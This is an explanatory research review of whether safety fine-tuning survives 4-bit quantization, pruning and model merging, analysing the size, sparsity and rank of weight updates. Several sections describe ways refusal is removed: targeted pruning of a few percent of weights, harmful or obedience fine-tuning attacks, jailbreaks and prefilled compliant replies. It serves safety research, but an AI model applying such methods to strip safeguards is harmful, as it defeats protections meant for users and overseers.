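# Does safety fine-tuning survive quantization, pruning and merging? The evidence from the size and structure of its weight changes

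## What safety fine-tuning changes and how models are compressed

Safety fine-tuning is the stage of a language model's training that teaches it to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. It comes after the model has learned language and facts from a very large body of text, and it changes the model's parameters, or weights, only slightly. People who run the model often change the weights again by rounding them so that the model fits on a laptop or phone, setting some to zero, or averaging them with another model's weights.

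Developers usually test refusal before a model is quantized, pruned or merged. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports that the chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by third parties with a single command. Each weight in a 4-bit copy takes one of sixteen values. People who make these copies tend to check that the model is still capable, but assume without testing that it still refuses what it should.

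### The safety update

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer takes a list of numbers x that represents the text so far, multiplies it by a matrix W, and passes on the result, y = Wx. One matrix can hold tens of millions of weights, and a model has hundreds of matrices. Most developers train and release models in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps between two and three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.0001 apart.

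Developers train models to refuse harmful requests mainly through supervised fine-tuning, followed by preference training or reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make a written refusal more probable in response to a harmful request. Preference training uses two replies to the same request and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with pairs prepared before training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies during training, a scoring rule grades them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable.

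In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) first applied supervised fine-tuning to several open models, with one pass through a mixture of refusals, answers to harmless requests and general instructions. They then applied DPO to pairs of the tuned model's own replies. The chat version of Llama-3.1-8B originally fulfilled 15.9% of their multilingual harmful prompts. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 1.7% but raised refusals of closely matched harmless prompts from 4.5% to 14.1%. After DPO, the model fulfilled 2.0% of the harmful prompts and refused 5.3% of the harmless ones.

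The safety update, written ΔW, is the difference, weight by weight, between the model after safety fine-tuning and the same model before it:

ΔW = W(after) − W(before)

The starting model is the model before the fine-tuning being studied. Subtracting a public base model's weights from those of its public chat version gives a ΔW that includes much more than safety training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists the training data of its chat model. Safety prompts make up 110,295 of the 2,152,112 prompts in supervised fine-tuning, about 5%, and 26,671 of the 259,922 in preference training, about 10%. The rest cover conversation, mathematics, programming, science and tool use, and the reinforcement learning that follows uses chat, mathematics and code. Supervised fine-tuning of the chat model also began from a sibling model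 that had already been trained to reason at length, so the difference includes that earlier training too. To isolate a safety update, a researcher has to fine-tune a model on safety data alone or have copies saved just before and just after a separate safety stage.

### Size, sparsity and rank

Updates of the same overall size can have very different structures. Consider two possible updates to a matrix of sixteen weights:

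```
A:  0.002  0      0      0         B:  0.001  0.001  0.001  0.001
    0      0.002  0      0             0.001  0.001  0.001  0.001
    0      0      0.002  0             0.001  0.001  0.001  0.001
    0      0      0      0.002         0.001  0.001  0.001  0.001
```

The Frobenius norm, a common measure of a matrix's size, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This norm is 0.004 for both A and B, although the individual changes in A are twice as large as those in B.

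Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, define the sparsity of an update as the share of weights it leaves unchanged. By this definition, A is 75% sparse and B is not sparse at all. For real models, they count a bf16 weight as unchanged if its values before and after the update differ by no more than 0.00001. This can miss changes to weights very close to zero, where bf16 can represent smaller differences. A sparse update does not make the model itself sparse, because the unchanged weights keep their old values rather than becoming zero.

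The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of simple patterns that add up to it, where each pattern is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. B has rank one because it is a column of four ones times a row of four entries of 0.001. A needs four patterns, the most that a matrix of its shape can need, so it has full rank. An update can therefore be sparse and full-rank, like A, or dense and low-rank, like B. LoRA, a popular and efficient fine-tuning method, forces updates to have low rank, but these updates normally change every entry of the matrices they modify.

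The structure of an update determines which inputs it affects. If x is (1, 1, 1, 1), B changes every output by 0.004 and A changes every output by 0.002. B has the larger effect because its smaller individual changes add up. If x is (1, −1, 1, −1), the changes in B cancel and the output stays the same, while A still shifts each output up or down by 0.002. Rounding, however, acts on the stored weights, so the size of each individual change matters a good deal.

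### Rounding, deleting and averaging weights

Quantization stores each weight as one of a few allowed values. In its simplest version, round-to-nearest, a program divides the weight by a step Δ, rounds to a whole number and stores that number:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this form. N is the number of bits, and max|w| is the largest absolute value among the weights that share the step. Four bits give sixteen whole numbers, from −8 to 7. If max|w| is 0.08, the 4-bit step is 0.01, and a weight of 0.024 rounds to 0.02, an error of −0.004. At 8 bits the step is 0.000625, and the same weight rounds to 0.02375, which is much closer. Except at the ends of the range, the rounding error is at most half a step.

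A single very large weight makes the quantization step coarse for every weight that shares its scale. Most formats therefore divide a matrix into small groups and give each group its own scale. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes the formats of llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models on ordinary computers. In its older formats, 32 weights share a scale. The newer "K-quants" divide each block of 256 weights into smaller groups and quantize the scales as well. Because the scales take up space and some formats mix precisions, a nominal 4-bit model uses more than four bits per weight. Kurt puts the popular Q4_K_M format at roughly 4.5 bits per weight, and the small models that Kaya converted to it used 5.00.

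llama.cpp stores all of these in a file format called GGUF. *Llamas on the Web* (Levine, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counted 177,691 compatible models on the public repository Hugging Face in May 2026.

Two other common methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to decide how to round. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in order, adjusting the remaining weights to offset the error so far. AWQ rescales weights before rounding so that the ones that most affect the layer's output lose the least precision. Either method can produce a file with the same format and number of bits as plain rounding, but with different stored values and therefore a different rounding error.

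Pruning sets a chosen share of a model's weights to zero. Magnitude pruning picks the weights closest to zero, and other methods also consider how much each weight contributes when the model processes sample text. Zeroing a weight removes both its original value and the change safety fine-tuning made to it.

Merging combines several fine-tuned models into one, usually by a weighted average. If two models share the starting weights W₀ and have updates ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, a merge that gives the first a share λ produces

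W₀ + λΔW₁ + (1 − λ)ΔW₂

Merging shrinks the first model's safety update to a fraction λ of its strength and adds the other model's update, without rounding any weights.

### Erasure, disturbance and survival

Take the weight of 0.024 again, and suppose that it was 0.023 before safety fine-tuning. At 4 bits both values become 0.02, so quantization erases the change. If the same happened to nearly every weight, the quantized chat model would be almost identical to the quantized starting model, and would answer any request that the starting model answered.

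Zhang and colleagues proposed this mechanism after finding that 4-bit quantization can bring back text that developers had trained a model to forget. They argue that this "unlearning" relies on very small training steps to preserve the model's other abilities. In three standard benchmarks, the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was at most 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama 3 8B. Unlearning then changes the weights so little that most round to the same value as before. Safety fine-tuning may have the same problem, since developers also want it to leave the model's other abilities intact.

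A small update does not necessarily disappear as a whole, because rounding deletes some changes and enlarges others. For example, a weight of 0.0245 that rises by the same 0.001 passes the midpoint at 0.025 and rounds to 0.03 instead of 0.02, a change ten times as large as the one training made.

Compression may weaken refusal even if it does not erase the safety update. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) groups quantization with random noise and hardware faults as generic perturbations that may be enough to weaken safety behaviour. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) offers a similar explanation for unlearning, in which forgetting holds only within a narrow range of weight values, so a small change can restore the forgotten text without returning the weights to their values before unlearning.

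Compression can therefore have three outcomes. In erasure, compression removes the update, so the compressed fine-tuned model matches the compressed starting model. In disturbance, the update remains, but compression error changes the model's behaviour anyway. In survival, the update remains and the model refuses much as it did before. These outcomes can also be mixed, for instance with erasure in some groups of weights but not in others.

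A fall in refusal alone cannot distinguish erasure from disturbance, because either could cause it. Telling them apart requires compressing the starting model in exactly the same way and comparing it with the compressed fine-tuned model. Under erasure, the two should match in weights and behaviour, whereas under disturbance they should still differ by something that resembles ΔW. For merging, the equivalent test is to repeat the merge with the starting model in place of the safety-tuned one.

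Researchers have put numbers on the weight comparison. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) uses the "bin-change fraction", the share of edited weights whose quantized value differs before and after the edit. A low fraction is weak evidence of erasure, though, since each weight that does change moves by at least a full step. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, avoid this difficulty by measuring how much of the original update remains in its original direction:

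ρ = ⟨ΔQ, ΔW⟩ / ‖ΔW‖², where ΔQ = Q(W(after)) − Q(W(before))

The angle brackets denote multiplying the two differences entry by entry and adding the products. A value of zero means that no change remains in the direction of the update, and a value of one means that the update remains at full strength. Yuan and Yuan use separate terms for the loss of a change in the weights ("snap-back") and the return of forgotten behaviour ("rebound"), which is sensible because one can occur without the other.

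Changes in refusal offer another clue to whether compression erases safety fine-tuning or disturbs it. Erasure moves a model back towards its starting point, which normally means less refusal, while disturbance could make it refuse more or less. Kaya notes that audits of quantized models disagree about the direction of the change.

### Measuring refusal

Researchers usually test a model's safety by sending it a set of harmful requests. The refusal rate is the share the model declines, and the attack success rate is the share it fulfils. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a badly compressed model may produce nonsense, which neither fulfils nor declines the request. Some test sets state the requests plainly, while others disguise them in a "jailbreak", such as a fictional scenario or a role-play. Some testers also write the first words of a compliant reply and let the model continue.

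The simplest way to label replies as refusals is to search for stock phrases such as "I cannot help with that", but a model can apologise and then comply, or decline in words that are not on the list. Many studies instead use a judge, a second language model that reads the request and the reply. The choice of method can decide the result. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) found that keyword matching and a judge gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart for one 4-bit model. Two judges agreed on 89.9% of 11,470 replies.

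However, agreement between judges does not show that either is right. Kaya labelled replies from three small models himself and compared his labels with a judge's, which agreed on between 78% and 90% of replies. For one model, Qwen2.5-3B, the judge labelled 21.1% of replies as harmful and Kaya labelled 38.3%. Much of the gap came from replies that the test had cut off at 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). Kaya counted a cut-off reply as harmful if it had clearly begun to comply, while the judge tended to count it only if the harmful content itself appeared.

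Tests also need to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, since a model can score perfectly on harmful prompts by refusing everything. Neuwinger and colleagues made harmless versions of harmful prompts by replacing only the dangerous terms. In their main tests, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, fulfilled at most 0.5% of the harmful prompts but refused between 32% and 45% of the harmless versions. The refusal range may be somewhat too high, because human raters accepted only 65% of the harmless labels they checked. The same check is needed after compression, because a quantized model that refuses more harmful and harmless requests alike has become more reluctant in general, but would look safer in a test that used only harmful prompts.

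## Measurements of how large, sparse and low-rank the weight changes are

Whether rounding can erase a safety update depends first on how large the individual weight changes are, then on how many weights changed and whether the changes form a few broad patterns whose effects add up. Researchers have measured all three, but seldom on a safety update alone. Most studies compared public models before and after a training stage that taught several skills at once, and the reinforcement learning studies mostly used mathematics and code. Their results apply to safety fine-tuning only as far as developers teach refusal with similar methods and settings.

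### The size of individual changes

In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of Llama-3.1-8B from those of three models fine-tuned from it. For each model, the differences formed a narrow bell-shaped curve around zero, with most at or near zero. The differences were much larger when they subtracted the same Llama weights from those of three models in the Mistral family, which has almost the same architecture but comes from a separate training run.

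Yuan and Yuan's figures for unlearning in Llama-2-7B allow a useful comparison between the size of the weight changes and the width of a 4-bit quantization step. When they kept the weights in 32 bits during training, the root mean square change (the square root of the average squared change) was about 0.00011, or roughly half a percent of a weight of 0.02. In their 4-bit GPTQ copies, weights rounded to zero if their absolute value was below a cutoff, which was typically between 0.0032 and 0.0049, depending on how many weights shared a scale. This cutoff is half a step, so the steps were about 0.006 to 0.010 wide. The typical change was therefore between a sixtieth and a ninetieth of a step.

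Safety fine-tuning probably changes the weights by a similar amount or less, judging by the learning rates. Yuan and Yuan used 0.00001. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B for safety with DPO at half that rate. Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO on a broader set of preferences at a twentieth of Yuan and Yuan's rate. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the number of training steps also affects how much the weights change.

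The learning rate and number of steps in a reinforcement learning run give a rough upper limit on how far each weight can move. Adam, the most common method for calculating weight changes during training, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained several models for 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003. A weight that moved by that amount in the same direction at every step would travel about 0.0012, less than a fifth of the narrowest 4-bit step above. Most weights would travel much less, because some of their movements cancel.

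### Sparse updates after reinforcement and preference training

Mukherjee and colleagues compared publicly released model weights from before and after each training stage, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement and preference training left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, which they summarise as changing 5% to 30% of the parameters. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged in the Tulu 3 and Eurus models.

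These shares depend a good deal on the tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated the count for twelve models with a tolerance of 0.00000001, which catches nearly every difference that bf16 can store. The table below shows six of them. KTO and SimPO are preference training methods like DPO, while PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning.

| Trained model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
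|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Mistral 7B | SimPO | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

At the tighter tolerance, training had changed between 12% and 50% of the weights in each of the twelve models. These changes are still much sparser than those from supervised fine-tuning, but the published minimum of 5% is in large part a result of the looser tolerance.

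The changes were spread across the layers, with nearly every matrix having a similar share of changed weights. The layer normalization parameters, which rescale a layer's values, were an exception and hardly changed. The update matrices were also almost full-rank. In the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues report rank, the average was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum possible for a matrix's shape.

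They attribute the sparsity mainly to the training text. Reinforcement learning uses replies the model has just written, and developers often run DPO after supervised fine-tuning on similar data, so the model already assigns high probability to most of the text. Two experiments that reversed the usual pattern support this explanation. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a selection of its own replies left 91.2% of weights unchanged, whereas DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged in two other models. Penalties that keep a model close to its starting point made little difference. A GRPO run with such a penalty left 69.8% of weights unchanged, and one without it left 68.8%.

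The name of a safety fine-tuning method is therefore not enough to predict whether its update is sparse. Training on refusals written by a person or another model should produce a dense update, and preference training on the model's own replies a sparser one.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether the unchanged weights mattered. They repeated a DPO run and a reinforcement learning run from the same starting points, but froze every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models did as well as the originals or slightly better on the test questions. In the DPO run, 94.0% of the weights ended with the same value as in the original run, and all of them agreed to within 0.0001. They take this as evidence that training works through a small subnetwork. But the same result would also follow if training had produced updates to nearly all the weights and the storage format had discarded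 most of them.

### How much of the sparsity comes from bf16

The bf16 format has a fixed number of significant digits, so its values lie further apart for larger weights. For a positive or negative weight w, the rule is:

If 2^e ≤ |w| < 2^(e+1), neighbouring values are 2^(e−7) apart, and a change smaller than 2^(e−8) rounds back to w.

bf16 rounds away any change to a weight w that is smaller than half the gap between w and the next representable value. (At an exact power of two, the gap on the side nearer zero is half as wide as the other.) Miahi and Belilovsky approximate the smallest change that survives as |w|/256.

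Whether bf16 stores a change of 0.00001 depends on the size of the weight. A weight of 0.02 lies between 2^−6 and 2^−5, where neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. The change is less than half that spacing, so it is rounded away. A weight of 0.001 lies between 2^−10 and 2^−9, where the spacing is only 0.0000076. Here the weight moves to the next value, so bf16 stores a change of 0.0000076. Mukherjee and colleagues would still have counted this weight as unchanged in their main results, because 0.0000076 is below their tolerance. The same applies to any weight smaller than about 0.002 that moves to a neighbouring value.

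Whether a dropped change is permanently lost depends on the training program. Many programs keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, add each change to it, and make a fresh bf16 copy for the model's calculations. Seven successive changes of 0.00001 to the weight of 0.02 add up to 0.00007 in the master copy, enough to move the bf16 copy to its next value. A program that keeps only bf16 weights rounds after every change, so these changes have no effect however many times they are repeated. Yuan and Yuan found that this froze 83% to 95% of weights in common unlearning programs. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports the same problem in models that control robots.

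Even with a master copy, few bf16 weights change from one training step to the next. Miahi and Belilovsky measured this in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. About 99% of the bf16 weights stayed exactly the same at each step, although about 99% of all weights had a non-zero gradient. At their learning rate of 0.000003, a typical step is large enough to change only weights with a magnitude below about 0.0008, and most weights are larger. They predicted from the sizes of the weights alone that bf16 would hide between 95% and 98% of single-step changes.

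This contradicts part of Mukherjee and colleagues' explanation. In one run, they found that 72% of the weights never changed between saved checkpoints, and they described those weights as untouched by training. But in a saved bf16 checkpoint, a weight that had no gradient looks the same as one that had many small changes that never reached half the spacing between adjacent bf16 values.

*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) directly compares the 32-bit and bf16 copies of the weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-weight model. In two reinforcement learning runs, about 5.4% of the weights in the 32-bit copy changed between one transfer of the weights and the next, but only 0.6% to 0.7% changed in the bf16 copy. The conversion to bf16 hid almost nine in ten of the changes. The other 95% of weights did not change in the 32-bit copy either, so the conversion does not explain why they stayed the same. That may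 be peculiar to this model, which uses only about a tenth of its weights for any one token.

These figures cover single steps or short intervals, and many small changes can add up over a full training run. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights before and after whole runs, using a threshold for change that scales with the size of the weight and so matches bf16 exactly. Reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for supervised fine-tuning. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning, 36% and 38%, came from two versions of a 1.5-billion-weight model with an unusually long run of more than 3,000 steps.

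They then raised the learning rate so that more changes would exceed half the spacing, and most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite a separate experiment in which storing weights in 32 bits removed most of the sparsity without improving performance. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most weights play no part in the training.

Zhu and colleagues do not think that rounding is the whole explanation, because the visible changes fall in similar places from one run to another. They compared five models trained from the same starting model with different data and methods. In one middle layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55% to 60% on their measure, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar pattern across two random seeds: 60.5% of the weights changed in one run had also changed in the other, compared with 36.7%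 expected by chance. Some of this overlap may come from bf16, which neither chance estimate accounts for. Small changes are more likely to show up in small weights, and the same weights are small at the start of every run.

Rounding also cannot explain the contrast with supervised fine-tuning, since the developers stored both kinds of model in bf16. More likely, supervised fine-tuning makes larger or more consistent changes. Miahi and Belilovsky note that it generally uses higher learning rates, and that their own reinforcement learning runs became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005. Unfamiliar text may also push weights in the same direction for longer, which would fit the finding about DPO on unfamiliar text. Reinforcement learning updates therefore look sparse largely because bf16 rounds away many of the small changes in a dense update. The changes that remain fall more often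 on small weights.

### Exact rank and stable rank

The finding that updates are nearly full-rank also needs care, because exact rank counts every pattern, however faint. If one entry of the matrix B from the previous section rises from 0.001 to 0.00101, its rank goes from one to two, although the matrix is practically the same. Rounding to bf16 changes the entries of an update irregularly, so a stored update would be nearly full-rank even if it had been low-rank before rounding.

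A more informative measure starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of row-times-column patterns in order of strength. The strength of each pattern is its singular value, written σ. The stable rank compares the size of the whole matrix with that of its strongest pattern:

stable rank = ‖ΔW‖² / σ₁²

Here ‖ΔW‖ is the Frobenius norm and σ₁ is the largest singular value. The stable rank is close to one if one pattern dominates, and it is k if k patterns are equally strong and the rest are absent. The diagonal matrix A from the previous section has a stable rank of four. B has a stable rank of one, and changing one of B's entries barely changes that value.

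Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, applied this measure to an update from safety training alone. They fine-tuned all the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to reason at length, on harmful requests paired with refusals. The update's stable rank was about 40 to 100 in most layers. This is far below the maximum, which is in the thousands for a model of this size, but much too high for a handful of patterns to describe the update well.

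A far simpler update was still enough to teach refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman repeated the training with rank-one LoRA adapters, which make every row of a matrix's change a multiple of the same vector. They adapted only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. LoRA made three models with 7 to 14 billion weights about as safe as full fine-tuning did. It also preserved most of their ability in mathematics, science and programming, which full fine-tuning reduced. Adapting one type of MLP matrix, or just sixteen middle layers, was often sufficient.

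The two results are compatible because full fine-tuning doesn't limit the rank of the weight changes, so their stable rank can be high even when the LoRA experiment shows that rank-one changes are enough. "Rank one" describes the update to each matrix, and the model had a separate update in each of many matrices. The tests also used only plain harmful requests, so they don't show whether such a small update would hold up against jailbreaks.

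### The strongest directions of a safety update

Perin and colleagues looked for a similarly small core inside a full update. They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on a public set of preferences about helpful and harmless replies, subtracted the original weights, and took the singular value decomposition of each update matrix. They then kept the k strongest patterns and discarded the rest:

W(before) + Proj_k(ΔW)

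Proj_k(ΔW) is the sum of those k patterns. The following table shows the size of this truncated update relative to the full one, averaged over all matrices, for the model trained on the largest set (65,600 examples). The last column squares this figure, which better shows how much of the update is left because the squared sizes of the parts add up to the squared size of the full update.

| Patterns kept per matrix | Size relative to the full update | Approximate share of squared size |
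|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.387 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.610 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.805 | 65% |
| 2,000 | 0.964 | 93% |

By this measure the update is not low-rank, since its ten strongest patterns account for only about 15% of it. Yet six patterns per matrix were enough to match the full update's attack success rate of zero. Three were enough for another Llama model with less safety training and for two Mistral models.

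The test for these truncated models was fairly easy because all 100 requests were plainly harmful. It also could not distinguish careful refusal from general unhelpfulness, and a judge model gave the fully trained Llama model an average of only 2.08 out of 5 for helpfulness on ordinary requests. The experiment supports only the claim that a few patterns are enough to stop this model from fulfilling obviously harmful requests.

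LoX, short for low-rank extrapolation, uses the same patterns to make refusal harder to remove by further fine-tuning. It leaves the full update in place and adds the strongest patterns a second time, multiplied by a factor α:

W(LoX) = W(before) + ΔW + α · Proj_k(ΔW)

With k = 6 and α = 1.25, Perin and colleagues compared the model with and without LoX after several kinds of further training. After training on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, the attack success rate was 7% with LoX and 52% without it. After training on 100 harmful examples, the rate was 9% with LoX and 63% without it. In a third attack, which trained the model to be absolutely obedient, LoX cut the average rate from 84% to 42%, but the three runs with LoX ranged from 12% to 77%. LoX also lowered helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79.

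Strengthening the whole update worked less well than strengthening only the top 100 patterns. At α = 1, the obedience attack still succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 7% when only the top 100 patterns were strengthened. At higher values of α, strengthening the whole update made the model write nonsense. The weaker patterns apparently contain much that is unnecessary for refusal.

### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

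A subspace is the set of directions that a group of patterns can produce together. Perin and colleagues call the directions of the strongest patterns the "safety subspace", which suggests that they are specific to safety. Their experiments show that those directions are sufficient for refusal, but do not rule out that other training affects them too.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) tests whether models have a distinct safety subspace by comparing the main directions of weight updates from safety training, helpful training and harmful training. If such a subspace exists, training that adds safety and training that removes it should both act on it, while ordinary helpful training should mostly avoid it. Instead, the harmful and helpful updates overlapped strongly. The paper concludes that models use these directions to learn many tasks, and finds no evidence of a distinct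 safety subspace.

Perin and colleagues have some evidence that further fine-tuning interferes with the top directions. After their model had also learned to solve mathematics problems, the ten strongest safety directions accounted for 0.218 of the size of the combined update, down from 0.387. They interpret this as erosion of the safety update, but the share would also fall if the mathematics training had only added changes in other directions, because the combined update would be larger. Models that kept a higher share tended to stay safer, but the comparison covers only four amounts of safety training.

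*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that, in models trained on artificial text from a formal grammar, safety updates to MLP matrices lay mostly in the left null space of the earlier weights. For a layer that computes y = Wx, this space contains the output directions along which Wx has no component for any input x. An update there adds new components to the layer's output without changing the existing ones.

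This is consistent with the finding of overlap, since helpful and harmful updates could both tend towards the same unused directions. It would help to explain how a small update can change a model's behaviour, because there would be no large existing output in the same direction to outweigh the new one. It is less certain how far this holds for models trained on ordinary text.

### Which weights refusal depends on

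The measurements so far concern ΔW, the change that training made to the weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked instead which weights a finished model needs in order to refuse. They scored every weight in Llama-2-chat separately for its importance to refusals and to ordinary instructions, then set to zero the weights that scored high only for refusals.

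Removing less than 3% of the weights in this way raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. When the attacker also used a jailbreak, removing less than 1% was enough. In a parallel experiment, removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in each layer's output, or about 2.5%, had a similar effect. Any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, so some successes may have been useless to an attacker.

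Excluding generally useful weights was essential. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest scores for refusal without this exclusion, accuracy fell to about 35%, and removing only the most important direction reduced it to 38%. Much of what refusal relies on is therefore shared with general ability, which is consistent with the overlap between updates, and the 3% includes only the part that they could separate.

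The 3% of weights critical to refusal are not necessarily among the 5% to 30% that reinforcement and preference training change. Wei and colleagues scored the chat model's weights without using ΔW. A weight can be critical to refusal even if safety training never changed it, for example if it helps the model recognise that a request is about weapons. The two sets might even tend to differ, because the score multiplies each weight by its gradient and so favours large weights, where bf16 is most likely to drop a small change.

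Nor does refusal survive just because its critical weights stay fixed. Wei and colleagues froze different shares of the most important safety weights and then fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions:

| Share of weights frozen | Attack success after 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
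| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing the weights helped with only ten examples, but hardly at all with fifty or more. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights. A compressed model could likewise stop refusing even if every weight on their list is unchanged, because errors in other weights alter the inputs to those on the list.

Freezing worked somewhat better for Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on another task and averaged its scores under four kinds of attack, where lower is safer. The average was 53.8 with no weights frozen, 34.0 with 10% frozen and 18.4 with half frozen. They then rewrote each weight matrix in terms of the main directions of its inputs when the model processes harmful requests and refusals. Freezing 10% of the entries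 in the rewritten matrices gave a score of 14.7, better than freezing half of the original weights. This suggests that the parts of the model needed for refusal are easier to isolate as directions than as individual weights.

### Which description fits which training method

"Small", "sparse" and "low-rank" are often used together for fine-tuning updates, but they hold for different kinds of training.

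| Training method | Share of bf16 weights changed | Rank of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning of all weights | 81% to 99% | Stable rank of about 40 to 100 for refusal training |
| Preference training, most public models | 12% to 50% | Nearly full exact rank |
| Preference training on unfamiliar text | About 93% | Not low-rank in the similar case of LoX, though a few patterns suffice for refusal |
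| Reinforcement learning | 8% to 64% | Nearly full exact rank |
| LoRA | Nearly all in the adapted matrices, before rounding | Low by design |

"Small" is the safest of the three descriptions. It fits the available measurements of full fine-tuning, and typical changes are probably a small fraction of a 4-bit quantization step, although the direct comparison comes from unlearning. "Sparse" fits the changes from most reinforcement learning and much preference training, but largely because of bf16 rounding. LoRA updates are low-rank, and so is the part of a full fine-tuning update that is enough for refusal, but the full update is not.

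Many developers combine these methods. Neuwinger and colleagues, for example, followed supervised fine-tuning with DPO on the model's own replies. The DPO update may well be sparse, but supervised fine-tuning changes most of the weights, so the combined safety update is likely to consist of many small changes spread across nearly every matrix.

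## Theory: what rounding, deleting and averaging do to a small weight change

The typical change from fine-tuning is probably far smaller than a 4-bit quantization step, so rounding cancels it in most weights. But the update as a whole can still survive, because the few weights that round to a new value move by a full step, much further than training moved them.

### The erasure argument

Zhang and colleagues explain the failure of unlearning with the round-to-nearest formula given earlier, Q(w) = Δ · Round(w / Δ), in which the step Δ is the largest absolute weight divided by 2^(N−1). Every weight between (i − ½)Δ and (i + ½)Δ becomes iΔ. Their example uses an unrealistically large maximum weight of 200. At 4 bits the step is 200/8 = 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. At 8 bits the step is about 1.56, so only weights between about −0.78 and 0.78 become zero. They argue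 that weight changes "must exceed the quantization step size" to affect the quantized model.

Later papers repeat the argument with small variations. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) sets the threshold at half a step. *DAQ* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weight that fine-tuning raises from 5.0 to 5.3. Rounding to the nearest whole number returns it to 5.0.

However, a change of any size can alter the rounded weight. It only has to move the weight across a boundary between two intervals, as *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) correctly states. In the example with a largest weight of 200, a rise of 0.2 is enough to move a weight of 12.4 across a boundary, but a weight of −12.4 can rise by 24.8 and still round to zero. The weight in Yu and colleagues' example went back to 5.0 because it started exactly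 on an allowed value, as far as possible from any boundary. If it had started at 5.3, the same rise would have taken it to 5.6, which rounds to 6.

### How much of the update remains on average

Suppose that the weights are spread evenly within their intervals and that fine-tuning raises each by a small amount δ. A weight crosses the boundary above it only if it started within δ of that boundary. Since each interval is Δ wide, the chance of this is δ/Δ. A weight that crosses jumps by a full step, and the rest do not move. The average change after rounding is therefore:

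(δ/Δ) × Δ + (1 − δ/Δ) × 0 = δ

This equals the change that training made. The same holds for reductions, with the signs reversed. Yuan and Yuan take this result from work on dither, the random noise that engineers add to a signal before rounding so that the errors average out. A language model's weights already lie at many different positions within their intervals, which has the same effect without added noise.

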